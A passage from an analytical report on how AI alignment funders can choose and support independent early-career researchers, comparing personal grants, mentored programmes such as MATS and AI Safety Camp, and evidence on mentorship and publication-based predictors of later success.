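# How AI alignment funders should select and support independent early-career researchers

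## Who pays for newcomers to alignment research, and what a funder must decide

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Some researchers examine a model's internal computations for signs of deception. Others design training methods that reward honest help rather than the appearance of it, or build monitors to detect misbehavior. Alignment is part of a wider field called AI safety, which also includes security and government policy, and funders mostly report their spending under the wider name.

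Many alignment researchers draw a salary from an AI company, a university or a nonprofit laboratory. In this report, an independent researcher is someone who instead works on a personal grant, without supervision from an employer or university. An early-career researcher has at most a few years of research experience, and the term includes software engineers, physicists and others who are changing careers. Someone who is both usually has little to show an employer and no institution through which to apply for public research money.

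Larkin (2026) points out in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* that most advice on entering the field assumes the reader is already a doctoral student, is a company intern or has a referral. The map covers funded routes for everyone else, and most of the programmes on it require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. But they run only once or twice a year, with short application windows, and by October many of the coming winter's cohorts had closed to applications. A newcomer who misses a window or is rejected can live on savings, take another job or ask a philanthropic funder for a grant.

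### The money in late 2026

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, an 80,000 Hours career guide from August 2026. The largest funder today is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. 80,000 Hours puts the 2025 total at over $400 million, a figure Coefficient shared privately. The two totals may cover different kinds of grant, and the published one is safer to use.

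Very little of this goes out as small grants to individuals. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026 whose numbers are often best guesses, lists 226 Coefficient grants for 2025, worth about $400 million, or an average of $1.8 million each. Manifund, an open platform where individual grantmakers make independent awards, made 234 grants that year totalling about $6 million, or an average of about $26,000 each. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making fast grants in 2026, planned to give about $4 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is now closing in favour of a successor, accounts for roughly $3 million more. Together, these funds that specialise in unknown individuals account for about $13 million a year, compared with Coefficient's billion. This comparison understates the money available to newcomers, because Coefficient also pays for career transitions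 and for training programmes that pass the money on as stipends.

More money may be coming. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff would have about $370 billion in charitable assets once both companies had gone public. Spending a tenth of that each year would provide $37 billion across all causes. Anthropic went public in November. At the offering price, its seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company also matches gifts of shares by its 5,300 employees, many of whom cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

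It is very uncertain how much money will reach AI safety. One per cent of $37 billion would slightly exceed everything Coefficient committed to the field in 2025. But the $37 billion estimate multiplies the value of two volatile companies by a guessed rate of spending, and Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* warns that the range of outcomes is much wider than a single number suggests. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that he had "basically no idea" what would happen. He is still planning for growth. On 30 November Coefficient committed a further $3.5 billion to global health, and Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, cited expected increases in philanthropic funding as a reason to spend faster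 now.

A crash in the AI industry could reduce the wealth of established donors as well as new ones. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another long-standing donor, already hold much of their wealth in AI. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted passed on an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Such a crash could leave a funder unable to renew grants that it had told newcomers to expect.

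### Is the shortage one of money or of attention?

People inside the large funders mostly say that the main limit on grantmaking is attention. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time, though he called the estimate low-confidence and spent only twenty minutes on it. While at Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw proposals that plausibly deserved money rejected or left waiting too long because nobody had time to evaluate them. His former colleague Muehlhauser (2026) wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually go unspent for another year. In September, Coefficient Giving again named staff time as the main limit on its growth.

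These accounts deserve some skepticism, since Hazell and Muehlhauser were both urging readers to become grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours, which repeats the point, gets most of its funding from Coefficient. One reader of Muehlhauser's post, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million and asked why they did not already have the money. Muehlhauser answered that some groups want a wider mix of donors, some could spend more but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and some were waiting for Coefficient to investigate them, which is the only one of the three reasons that reflects a shortage of staff. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient, had agreed in an earlier comment that capacity had held back grants, but he added that when his team looked for what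 it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

The claim is easier to believe for small grants to individuals, because they require many more decisions to give away the same amount of money. A grantmaker who has to give away $30 million a year in grants of $60,000 must make 500 of them, or two every working day. The same person could meet the target with a handful of large grants to established groups. Coefficient has moved towards larger grants. Of its grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks, the category that includes AI, it made most in 2026, and it recently approved $160 million for a single new alignment organisation. Funders who want to support newcomers therefore need a procedure that picks well while using little expert time on each applicant.

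### A hypothetical round

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 600 newcomers apply to a funder for personal grants. A quick screening leaves 150, and after a fuller review the funder makes 40 grants averaging $60,000, for a total of $2.4 million. It funds one in fifteen applicants and roughly one in four of those who pass screening. Funding all 600 at the same average would cost $36 million.

Choosing the right 40 applicants depends partly on reliability, the degree to which repeated or independent assessments of the same applicant agree. If two reviewers separately rank the 150 applicants and their top 40s share only 15 names, reliability is low, because chance alone would produce an overlap of about 11.

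Validity is how well an assessment predicts the result the funder cares about. Reviewers' scores have high validity if the applicants with the best scores are doing the best alignment research three years later. Low reliability limits validity. In the standard statistical model, a score's correlation with any later result cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a score with a reliability of 0.25 can have a correlation of at most 0.5. High reliability does not guarantee high validity, because reviewers who all favour graduates of famous universities will agree with one another whether or not that preference predicts anything.

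The counterfactual effect of a grant is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. If a grantee would otherwise have taken a paid doctoral place on the same topic, the grant will have changed little, even if the grantee does excellent work.

This last quantity can conflict with the others. Applicants whom every other funder has refused depend most on the grant, but those funders may have had good reasons to refuse them. Economists call the general problem adverse selection. An open offer tends to attract a worse pool, such as projects that better-informed funders have declined. 80,000 Hours accepts that this problem exists but argues that philanthropy is far from an efficient market, so good projects go unnoticed. It also quotes a Coefficient grantmaker on two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and founded an organisation with Coefficient's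 seed money. Both had other offers, and she thought Coefficient would probably have lost them if it had decided more slowly. They were not newcomers, but a newcomer weighing a six-month grant against a permanent job faces the same choice with less to fall back on.

### Why a few grants may carry the rest

Funders of early-stage work often expect most grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal. 80,000 Hours argues that one big success could more than make up for the rest of a grantmaker's bets. The favourite example, which Hazell takes from Berger, is a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to a students' side project that grew into MATS, now one of the field's main training programmes. However, a funder picked this example afterwards from its own record, and the money went to a programme rather than a person. Hazell also admits that he cannot share many of the most impressive cases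 he knows. The belief is plausible, but these examples cannot show how uneven the returns on individual newcomers are.

How much effort selection deserves depends heavily on how much more the best applicants would produce than the rest. Suppose that, with a grant, 3 of the 600 applicants would produce work worth 100 units each and everyone else would produce work worth 1. A funder who chose 40 applicants at random would fund an average of 0.2 exceptional applicants, for a total of about 60 units. A funder whose procedure gave each of the three a 50% chance of a grant would fund an average of 1.5, for a total of about 190 units. Doubling the output of every ordinary grantee in the random draw would raise its total only to about 100. If the exceptional applicants' work were worth 5 units each instead of 100, the better procedure would raise the total by only 13% over the random draw, and a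 quick procedure would do nearly as well as a thorough one.

Strong skew also makes it hard to learn whether a procedure works. In the 100-unit case, the random draw selects at least one exceptional applicant in about 19% of rounds. The good procedure misses all three in one round out of eight, if the three chances are independent. A funder judging by one round could easily credit a procedure that was only lucky or reject one that was good, and even that evidence would take years to arrive. Newcomers are even harder to judge because they have so little past work.

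Funders willing to back long shots still need to check for potential harm, because a bad grant can do worse than waste $60,000. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours about grants they regretted, including support for low-quality research that discredited a promising approach.

### The decisions, in order

For the invented round, the funder has eight things to settle.

1. What kind of support to offer. The money could pay for independent research, for an upskilling grant (which pays someone to learn the skills rather than to deliver a result) or for a place in a mentored programme, a fixed-length scheme that provides a supervisor, peers and usually a stipend.
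2. How to screen 600 applications down to 150, and on what evidence: past work, a short test, references or the written plan.
3. How to review the 150, including how many people read each application and what they score.
4. What to do about close calls. Some applicants will be obvious choices, but those ranked thirtieth and fiftieth may be nearly impossible to tell apart, and the funder can discuss them further or draw lots.
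5. Who decides. A committee could vote, one officer could choose, or the funder could divide the budget among regrantors, people who award it on their own judgement.
6. How fast to act, and how much checking to give up for the sake of speed.
7. On what terms to pay: the size and length of each grant, any conditions, and the prospects of renewal.
8. How to find out what the $2.4 million produced.

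Measurement comes last on the list, but the funder has to plan for it before the round opens. To estimate the counterfactual effect of its grants, the funder needs some data on what happened to the 560 applicants it rejected. They will have little reason to answer a questionnaire two years later unless the funder asked for their agreement when they applied.

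## Working alone or in a mentored programme

In the invented round, an average grant of $60,000 could pay for a newcomer to work or study alone for most of a year, or go towards a place in a mentored programme. Some people do both. Marius Hobbhahn began doing alignment research alongside his doctorate in 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. He said the personal grant settled his worries about money and a stable career, and encouraged him because someone had thought he was worth betting on. MATS gave him time to develop a research agenda, and he found his first colleagues there. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) includes his account and several others. Bergal, who funds training programmes at Coefficient Giving, says she partly cherry-picked the stories. They show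 what each kind of support can do for someone who succeeds, but not how often it does.

### What each route provides and how it fails

A personal grant pays for a researcher's time and lets them choose the topic. It is simple to administer, and it can support an idea that no established researcher is pursuing. However, nobody has to read the grantee's work, so a newcomer may spend four months on an experiment with a flaw that an experienced colleague would have noticed in the plan. Working alone can also be lonely and stressful. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, one respondent called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another had found short-term grants too stressful to continue.

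A mentored programme gives researchers someone to read their work and usually an office full of peers. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, mostly in Berkeley and London, and many of the mentors work at AI companies. In the winter 2027 cohort, MATS will pay fellows $6,400 a month for 12 weeks and cover their housing, meals and travel. The MATS website lists another $24,000 of computing per fellow. The stipend and computing together come to $43,200, before rent, food and staff, so three months at MATS could cost more than the invented funder's average grant. About three-quarters of fellows continue in a funded extension of six to twelve months, according to MATS's call for its summer 2026 cohort.

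Other programmes cost less. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* offers a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000, £2,000 for accommodation and at least £2,500 for computing. About 70% of recent fellows continued on funded extensions of up to six months. AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into project teams for a few weeks, costs far less than Pivotal, partly because it does not pay participants enough to live on.

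All mentored programmes depend on experienced researchers, who are scarce. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and reported that many technical organisations could not take on more juniors, even when they had the money, because they lacked senior people to supervise them. Supervising each of the invented round's 40 grantees for an hour a week would take up one senior researcher's whole working week. About 2,200 people applied for the roughly 120 places in MATS's summer 2026 cohort, so most newcomers who want a mentor there will not get one.

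Mentors also limit what newcomers work on. A MATS fellow joins a "stream" built around the research agenda of one or more mentors, and an applicant whose question falls outside every stream has to change the question or go elsewhere. How much newcomers gain also depends on the mentor, and respondents to the 2024 survey got less from those who had little time for them or little experience of mentoring.

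Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, has argued that many of its rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers who have no better option than MATS, and that independent research is worse for them. He describes the alternative to MATS as junior researchers winning a grant, moving to a research hub and hoping that a mentor answers their emails. He has an obvious interest in the comparison, but a funder can partly fix the lack of assured mentorship he describes. It can ask anyone applying for a personal grant to name an experienced researcher who has agreed to read their work, and it can pay that researcher for the time.

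### What became of early personal grants

There is little evidence on what personal grants produce. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up the recipients of 23 grants at least two years after they received the money, and compared what he could find with what the fund had hoped for. When the fund made these grants, in November 2018 and April 2019, it had begun to make more speculative grants, some of which drew scathing criticism at the time.

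| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. The share could be as high as 74% if all six grants with very little information went well. Sempere followed up on some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing, and learned that a few had unpublished or hard-to-find work. He summarised the success rate as 30 to 40%, which is lower than the 48% from his counts and closer to the share of money that went to grants that met or beat expectations (41%). He found the figure intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

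These numbers have several weaknesses. Sempere relied on brief searches of Google and two online forums, and mostly did not contact the grantees. He left out five further grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Some of the grants he assessed were not for research. One paid for Robert Miles's videos about alignment, whose average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and another supported a community centre in Moscow. Because he measured success against expectations, a modest project that achieved its aim counts as much as an important one. He considered only in passing what the grantees would have done without the money.

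Sempere observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to fare significantly better, which is directly useful for choosing between the two routes. He suggested a model in which people pursue a direction unpaid, show that they can do it and later get paid, though he warned that this has tradeoffs. The most obvious is that a funder following the model will mostly find people who could afford to work unpaid.

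Later testimony about grants for newcomers is more pessimistic. One former MATS participant, who had benefited from early-career support and met many other recipients, wrote that grantmakers had tried upskilling and career-transition grants many times, but that these had produced no field-changing research so far. Many in the same MATS cohort received grants to continue their work, and to the writer, relatively little seemed to have come of those grants. The writer had no statistics, and wanted grantmakers to set a higher bar for such grants rather than stop making them.

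Another researcher replied that funders had not yet tried the idea properly. A proper trial would commit money for at least two years, ask for a less finished agenda and let experienced alignment researchers judge how each person's thinking developed. This is a reasonable complaint about grants that last a few months, but the proposed trial is much closer to mentoring than to funding alone.

The absence of a breakthrough is weak evidence. If one newcomer in 200 eventually produced field-changing work, a funder that funded 100 newcomers would have about a 61% chance of seeing none. The lack of ordinary useful results should worry funders more, but there is little evidence on that beyond Sempere's table and the impressions of people who knew the grantees.

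### AI Safety Camp and the price of a new researcher

Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, tried to estimate the cost of producing a new alignment researcher. They counted people who became researchers and would not have joined the field without the camp. This test is narrower than Sempere's and closer to what a funder wants to know.

Holton and Yagudin traced the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which ran online. Twenty-one had no relevant publications before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project or work that followed from it. Holton and Yagudin then removed people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, who might well have changed careers anyway. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

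A separate survey of participants from every camp got replies from only 24 of 249 people. Four of them said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment work. If it was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate is 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin estimated the rate at 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence.

To estimate the cost per new researcher, they combined this rate with the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year and assumed about 100 participants. The lowest budget with the highest rate gives $6,000, and the highest budget with the lowest rate gives $60,000. The report's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from the other two combinations.

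For comparison, they used the Long-Term Future Fund's database to estimate that a year of upskilling cost an average of $53,000. This is the cost per new researcher only if every grant produces a researcher who would not otherwise have become one, which is a very generous assumption. If half the grants did so, year-long grants would cost $106,000 per new researcher, and at the camp's own rate of about one in ten, they would cost $530,000. Six-month grants would cost half as much.

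The comparison is biased towards the camp in other ways. A budget of $60,000 to $300,000 is $600 to $3,000 per participant, which is too little to cover living costs. Participants pay those themselves, whereas an upskilling grant is meant to cover them. After the camp, newcomers may still need a grant, a fellowship or a degree before they can do useful research, and the funder may have to pay for that too. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that the camp and the grants serve people at different stages.

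Also, the success rate describes camps four to six, but the budgets were proposals for later ones. The camp had grown from 32 participants in its fourth edition to 130 in its ninth, and a larger camp has to find more project leads and accept more applicants. With only eight successes out of 101, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. If the rate were 1.6%, each new researcher would cost between about $37,000 and $187,000, and the camp might have no advantage.

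A more basic problem is that the assessors had no comparison group, such as applicants the camp had narrowly rejected, to help them decide whose careers resulted from the camp. They judged from each person's history whether the change would have happened anyway. Someone with no research background who applies to an AI safety programme is already trying to enter the field, and might have found another way in within the year. Holton and Yagudin list this as a potential issue, but excluding people with research experience does not solve it.

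The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment. Arb Research's two directors had attended the camp themselves, and one of them, Gavin Leech, appears in the report as a representative example of the researchers the camp produced. Sam Holton carried out the investigation independently, but the directors and the organisers could comment before publication. He wrote that he had expected to find almost no one whose path had really changed and was surprised by the number who had. Funders can believe him and still discount the estimate, because few consultants would publish a damning verdict on a client run by their friends.

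A funder can reasonably conclude that the camp has turned a few people into researchers, at a price that compares well with most alternatives if someone else supports them afterwards. The report does not show that the camp beats personal grants by a factor of two or four. It also does not measure how good the new researchers are, which matters a great deal if a few of them produce most of the value.

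### What happened to people who went through MATS

MATS has published more about its alumni than most programmes. Its 2024 survey covered the first four cohorts, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 people replied, or 46% of those cohorts. MATS reported that 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or on methods for controlling AI, and a further 29% were doing alignment research independently. So more than a third of the respondents who had stayed in alignment were working independently. They were doing so after a mentored programme, so the invented funder could expect MATS alumni among its 600 applicants.

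The 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni in total. If none of those who didn't reply had stayed in alignment, the share who stayed would be 36% instead of 78%. The true share is surely between the two, because alumni who have left a field are less likely to answer a questionnaire about it, but some still do.

The results for publications are similar. Among the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or after the programme, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. 78% said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Combining these two answers makes it hard for a funder to judge how much difference MATS made, since "possibly" is compatible with a very small effect. The answers overlapped, and 24% said MATS had sped up the publication, usually by six months or less.

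Respondents were clearer about what had helped them. Mentorship was a large part of the programme's value for 72% of them, and 82% said the same of their peers. A research collaborator was among the people 63% had met. Researchers on personal grants have to find mentors, peers and collaborators themselves. The stipend seems to have mattered less, at least to those who could afford to attend, since 30% would have come without one.

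By its next survey, in the third quarter of 2025, MATS had 123 replies, and it analysed 106 of them by cohort. About 64% of the 106 reported at least one publication since the programme. The rate was 70% or more in most of the fourth to seventh cohorts, but 40% and 33% in the two most recent cohorts, whose members had had little time to publish. MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its effect, because engaged and successful alumni are the most likely to reply.

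Some of the analysis is also hard to trust. It shows very high shares of each cohort at AI safety organisations and also at frontier AI companies (94% and 100% in one group), so either the categories overlap heavily or someone made a coding error. The written summary ranks connections and a stronger CV above skills as benefits of the programme, but participants mentioned skills most often (32 times), followed by a stronger CV (30), connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The differences are small, so a funder should not design anything around the order.

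The newest figures come from recruitment pages. In 2025, MATS told applicants that 80% of those who had graduated before that year were working on AI safety or security and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. By November 2026, its website put the share working in the field at 75% for everyone who had graduated before 2026, and listed more than 215 publications and 17,000 citations. The drop may only reflect a different group of people or a slightly different definition. Most alumni seem to stay in the field, and this evidence is more reliable than the surveys because MATS can look up where people work without waiting for a reply.

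Some of the others go on to work on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. In a comment on Hazell's *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (2025), Michael Dickens cited data showing that about 10% of MATS alumni do this work. In the 2024 survey, one of 72 respondents reported doing it. The figures cover different years, but the gap is about what one would expect if people who move to capabilities work tend not to answer alignment surveys. Whether one such person offsets the eight who work on safety depends on how much harm a funder thinks capabilities work does, a question Bergal's readers debated without settling.

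These figures don't show how many alumni would be in the field without MATS. The programme is highly selective, and the people it admits would have done better than average anyway. Julian Hazell, who had both a personal grant and a place on a comparable fellowship in AI governance, told Bergal that he would probably have entered the field regardless, but that the two together made him useful much sooner. This may be common, in which case funders are mostly paying for people to contribute sooner, and should be wary of claims that count each alumnus as someone the field would otherwise have lacked.

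In 2023, Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to do so, and asked them to name the four things that had most influenced their careers. A quarter named a university group and 2% named MATS. MATS was then very new, Coefficient funds many of the programmes that people named, and the team recruited some respondents through those same programmes. Still, the result suggests that many careers depend on something that comes earlier and costs less than either of the invented funder's two options.

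### Mentors and later success in other sciences

Much larger samples are available in science more broadly. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) combined records of who mentored whom with publication records for nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. The study matched researchers with similar records and compared those whose mentors later won prizes with those whose mentors did not. Students of the future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win a prize themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or be among the most cited in their field.

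The study compares one kind of mentor with another, as Brian Uzzi explained to Chemistry World. Everybody in the sample had a mentor, so it cannot show what happens to someone without one, such as an independent researcher. Matching also cannot fully account for qualities that a brilliant supervisor sees in an applicant but a database doesn't record. Most students of great scientists never win a prize or enter the Academy, because both are very rare.

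Ma and colleagues found that students did best when they moved to original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with the mentor. They attribute this to good mentors passing on tacit knowledge, such as how to pick a problem, which people learn by working beside someone. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight that mentors pass this on best face to face, and that students must then use it to break new ground. This is a reason for MATS and similar programmes to work in person and not to keep newcomers on a mentor's agenda for long. Twelve weeks on a mentor's project may be a good start, but two years may be too long.

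Studies that compare mentored people with unmentored ones find much smaller effects. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence*, a paper on mentoring for female undergraduates, cites a review of 166 studies in which having a mentor correlated at 0.19 with academic success and –0.11 with dropping out. The first correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation between students. Most of these students already had teachers, courses and classmates. An independent alignment researcher may have none of these, so a mentor could matter more to them, though no study has tested this.

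A famous mentor can also have too many students. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) studied chemists, neuroscientists and physicists. It measured group size by counting the students who shared a person's mentor within five years of that person's graduation, and counted people as surviving in academia if they later trained at least one student. Among people who graduated in the 1990s, survival was 30 to 40% lower for those from the largest quarter of groups than for those from the smallest quarter. Survivors from large groups were cited more than survivors from small ones.

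Xing and colleagues suspect that students in large groups compete for the mentor's time. MATS alumni also complain about busy mentors, but MATS has only slightly more fellows than mentors, so the mentors are busy with their full-time jobs rather than with other fellows. A funder paying for places should therefore ask how many hours a week each mentor has promised, and give that more weight than the mentor's fame.

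Adding a second adviser is an inexpensive improvement. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, followed over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and nearby fields, and found that doctoral students with several supervisors later trained more students of their own than those with one. When the supervisors came from very different specialities, both outstanding careers and complete failures were more common. A funder who expects a few grantees to produce most of the value might accept more failures in exchange for more outstanding careers.

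### If AI soon does much of the research

All of this assumes that newcomers will have time to use their training. One reader of Bergal's post guessed in March 2026 that perhaps half of the people who start studying AI safety in the next year would never catch up with the best AI systems at research. The reader expected AI to outdo top human experts by about 2028, and would already have been moving money away from the earliest stages of training.

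The objection rests partly on the cost of training per working year. If training a researcher costs $30,000, that is $3,000 per working year if they work for ten years, but $15,000 if AI makes them redundant after two. The table also shows this calculation for upskilling grants, using Holton and Yagudin's figure of $53,000 a year and two assumed success rates.

| Route | Cost per new researcher | Per year, if ten useful years | Per year, if two useful years |
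|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, at the top of its headline range | $30,000 | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| One-year upskilling grant, if half create a researcher | $106,000 | $10,600 | $53,000 |
| One-year upskilling grant, if one in ten does | $530,000 | $53,000 | $265,000 |

Holton and Yagudin also estimated that paying an existing alignment researcher from grants costs about $80,000 a year. Adding $15,000 of training per working year to that is tolerable even if the career lasts only two years, but adding $265,000 is not. A short horizon therefore weakens the case for cheap training much less than the case for long grants to people who will probably not become researchers, or who would have become researchers anyway. The year spent on an upskilling grant also uses up part of the horizon.

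The calculation changes if support speeds up people who would have become researchers anyway. Starting useful work six months sooner adds 5% to a ten-year career but 25% to a two-year one. If timelines are short, a grant that saves a capable person six months of part-time work and job applications loses less of its value than one meant to produce a researcher who would otherwise never have become one.

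Commenters have disputed the objection's premises in several replies. One, under Bergal's post, wrote that people, including some university students, often go from first involvement to useful work in less than a year. Another denied that most of the benefit comes from research, and pointed to people who help governments and the public understand the risks. The original commenter accepted this for policy and communications but not for research, arguing that research mentors would have no reason to help a newcomer who could not help them in return. This last point matters most to a funder of alignment researchers, because it implies that programmes could lose their mentors well before AI replaces every junior researcher.

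The essay *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two ways human work might combine with AI's. If the two add up, humans will soon contribute a small share of the total, and training more people will achieve little. If humans direct and check the work of many AI researchers, their understanding multiplies what the AI produces, and skill built now will be far more valuable later. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even an unfinished human research agenda can help, because people can give it to AI researchers instead of relying on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

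The multiplicative model is less encouraging for newcomers than it looks, because if judgement multiplies AI's output, a senior researcher with a thousand AI assistants gains much more than a beginner with the same number. The interviews MATS carried out in late 2025 suggest that something like this had begun. Employers said that experienced engineers noticed and corrected badly designed AI-written code, while junior ones often accepted it and built systems that others had to rewrite. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, but technical teams still strongly preferred people who could run experiments quickly on an established agenda.

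These impressions came from 23 people a year ago, and AI has improved a great deal since. Direct measurements of what a junior alignment researcher adds in 2026 would be far better evidence. Counting papers will not provide them, because we can no longer tell from a newcomer's name on a paper who did the experiments. Employers' behaviour is more informative. The share of MATS alumni who work in the field has stayed high, but that share mostly reflects people hired in earlier years.

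David Africa concludes that funders should stop paying for the capacity to implement ideas and invest in people with research taste, meaning a sense of which questions are worth asking. This goes somewhat too far for a funder of newcomers, since most people acquire taste by running experiments and seeing which ones were a waste of time. But the invented funder should probably avoid year-long grants to learn skills that AI agents already have, such as routine machine-learning programming, and prefer support that has the newcomer making and defending research decisions within the first few weeks.

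### Matching the route to the applicant

A mentored programme is the better default for someone with strong technical skills who has not yet carried a research project from a question to a result. A mentor can spot gaps they don't know they have. The programme also helps them find their next job. Employers told MATS that they relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a reference from a researcher they trusted, and a year of working alone provides neither. They also said that three months is often too short to tell who can work independently and who does well only under close supervision. An extension helps, so a funder paying for places should budget for one.

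Personal grants suit applicants who have already finished something on their own, even something small. They also suit people with a question that no available mentor works on, people who cannot move or who care for relatives, and programme alumni who need a few months to finish a project before starting a job. Any of these applications is much stronger if it names someone who will read drafts every week or two. An upskilling grant makes sense for a specific missing skill, such as when a mathematician has an agenda but cannot yet train a model, if the plan includes a test of whether they have learned it. People who are unsure whether they want to do this work can find out in a part-time programme like AI Safety Camp without leaving their jobs.

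Some applicants should do a doctorate instead of working alone or joining a mentored programme. A doctorate provides years of supervision, and other funders often cover it; government support for a US graduate student is roughly $60,000 a year. It suits theoretical work and anyone whose supervisor cares about alignment. It also has the longest delay of any route, so the timing objection applies to it most strongly. A funder who accepts that objection could pay for a doctoral student's summer with an alignment mentor, or for a second adviser, instead of the whole degree.

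A job with a good supervisor usually beats both a grant and a programme, because it offers daily feedback and the employer pays. Such a job is almost the only option for people who want to build safety measures into AI companies' products. MATS's interviewees said that nobody can learn this work outside those companies, and that it needs senior engineering skills that take years in industry to develop. One alumnus told MATS in 2024 that staying in a machine-learning job would plausibly have made them a better engineer. The comparison changes if the job is building more capable AI, and the salary is then a poor measure of the value of keeping the applicant out of it.

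The last option is to pay an organisation to take the newcomer on. This provides colleagues and a shared agenda for about the cost of a salary, but funding the junior post alone will often fail because most organisations are short of supervision. The invented funder could offer a host $60,000 for the newcomer and a further sum to free a senior researcher to supervise for half a day a week. If no host can spare that time, a newcomer who joined one would still be working alone.

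## What predicts a young researcher's later output

Sempere's follow-up of early Long-Term Future Fund grants suggested that people who had already done similar work fared better, but it covered only 23 grants. Studies of scientific careers cover thousands of people, and universities and employers have studied their own selection methods for decades. Nearly all of these studies follow people who had already passed a selection process, which can make a useful predictor look useless.

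### Publication records

The h-index is a common measure of a scientist's record. A scientist has an h-index of 10 if ten of their papers have at least ten citations each. In 2012 Acuna, Allesina and Kording published a formula for predicting it. The five inputs are the current h-index, the number of articles, the years since the first article, the number of different journals and the number of articles in high-impact journals (Northwestern University, *Predicting the Future Success of Scientists*, 2012). They tested the formula on about 3,000 neuroscientists who had published their first paper 5 to 12 years earlier and had at least four papers with four or more citations. It accounted for 67% of the variation in h-index five years later, compared with about 50% for the current h-index alone (Singer, *Crystal ball*, 2012).

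Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, argued that much of this success comes from the measure itself. An h-index never falls, so its future value includes its present value. Suppose all scientists are equally able and each year's gain is pure luck. The correlation between the h-index after *t* years and its value *d* years later is then √(*t*/(*t* + *d*)). For scientists two years into their careers, a five-year forecast would account for 2/7 of the variation, or 29%. For scientists eight years in, it would account for 62%, which is close to the formula's 67% even though the model assumes no differences in ability.

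Penner and colleagues analysed 762 real careers in physics, biology and mathematics. Their forecasts were much worse when they predicted the gain in h-index instead of the total, and worst for assistant professors and other young researchers. They also compared the papers people wrote in their first five years with those they wrote in the next five. The correlation was low but real among prominent physicists, and much smaller among younger researchers. They treat the results for prominent scientists as an upper limit, because that group leaves out people whose careers stalled.

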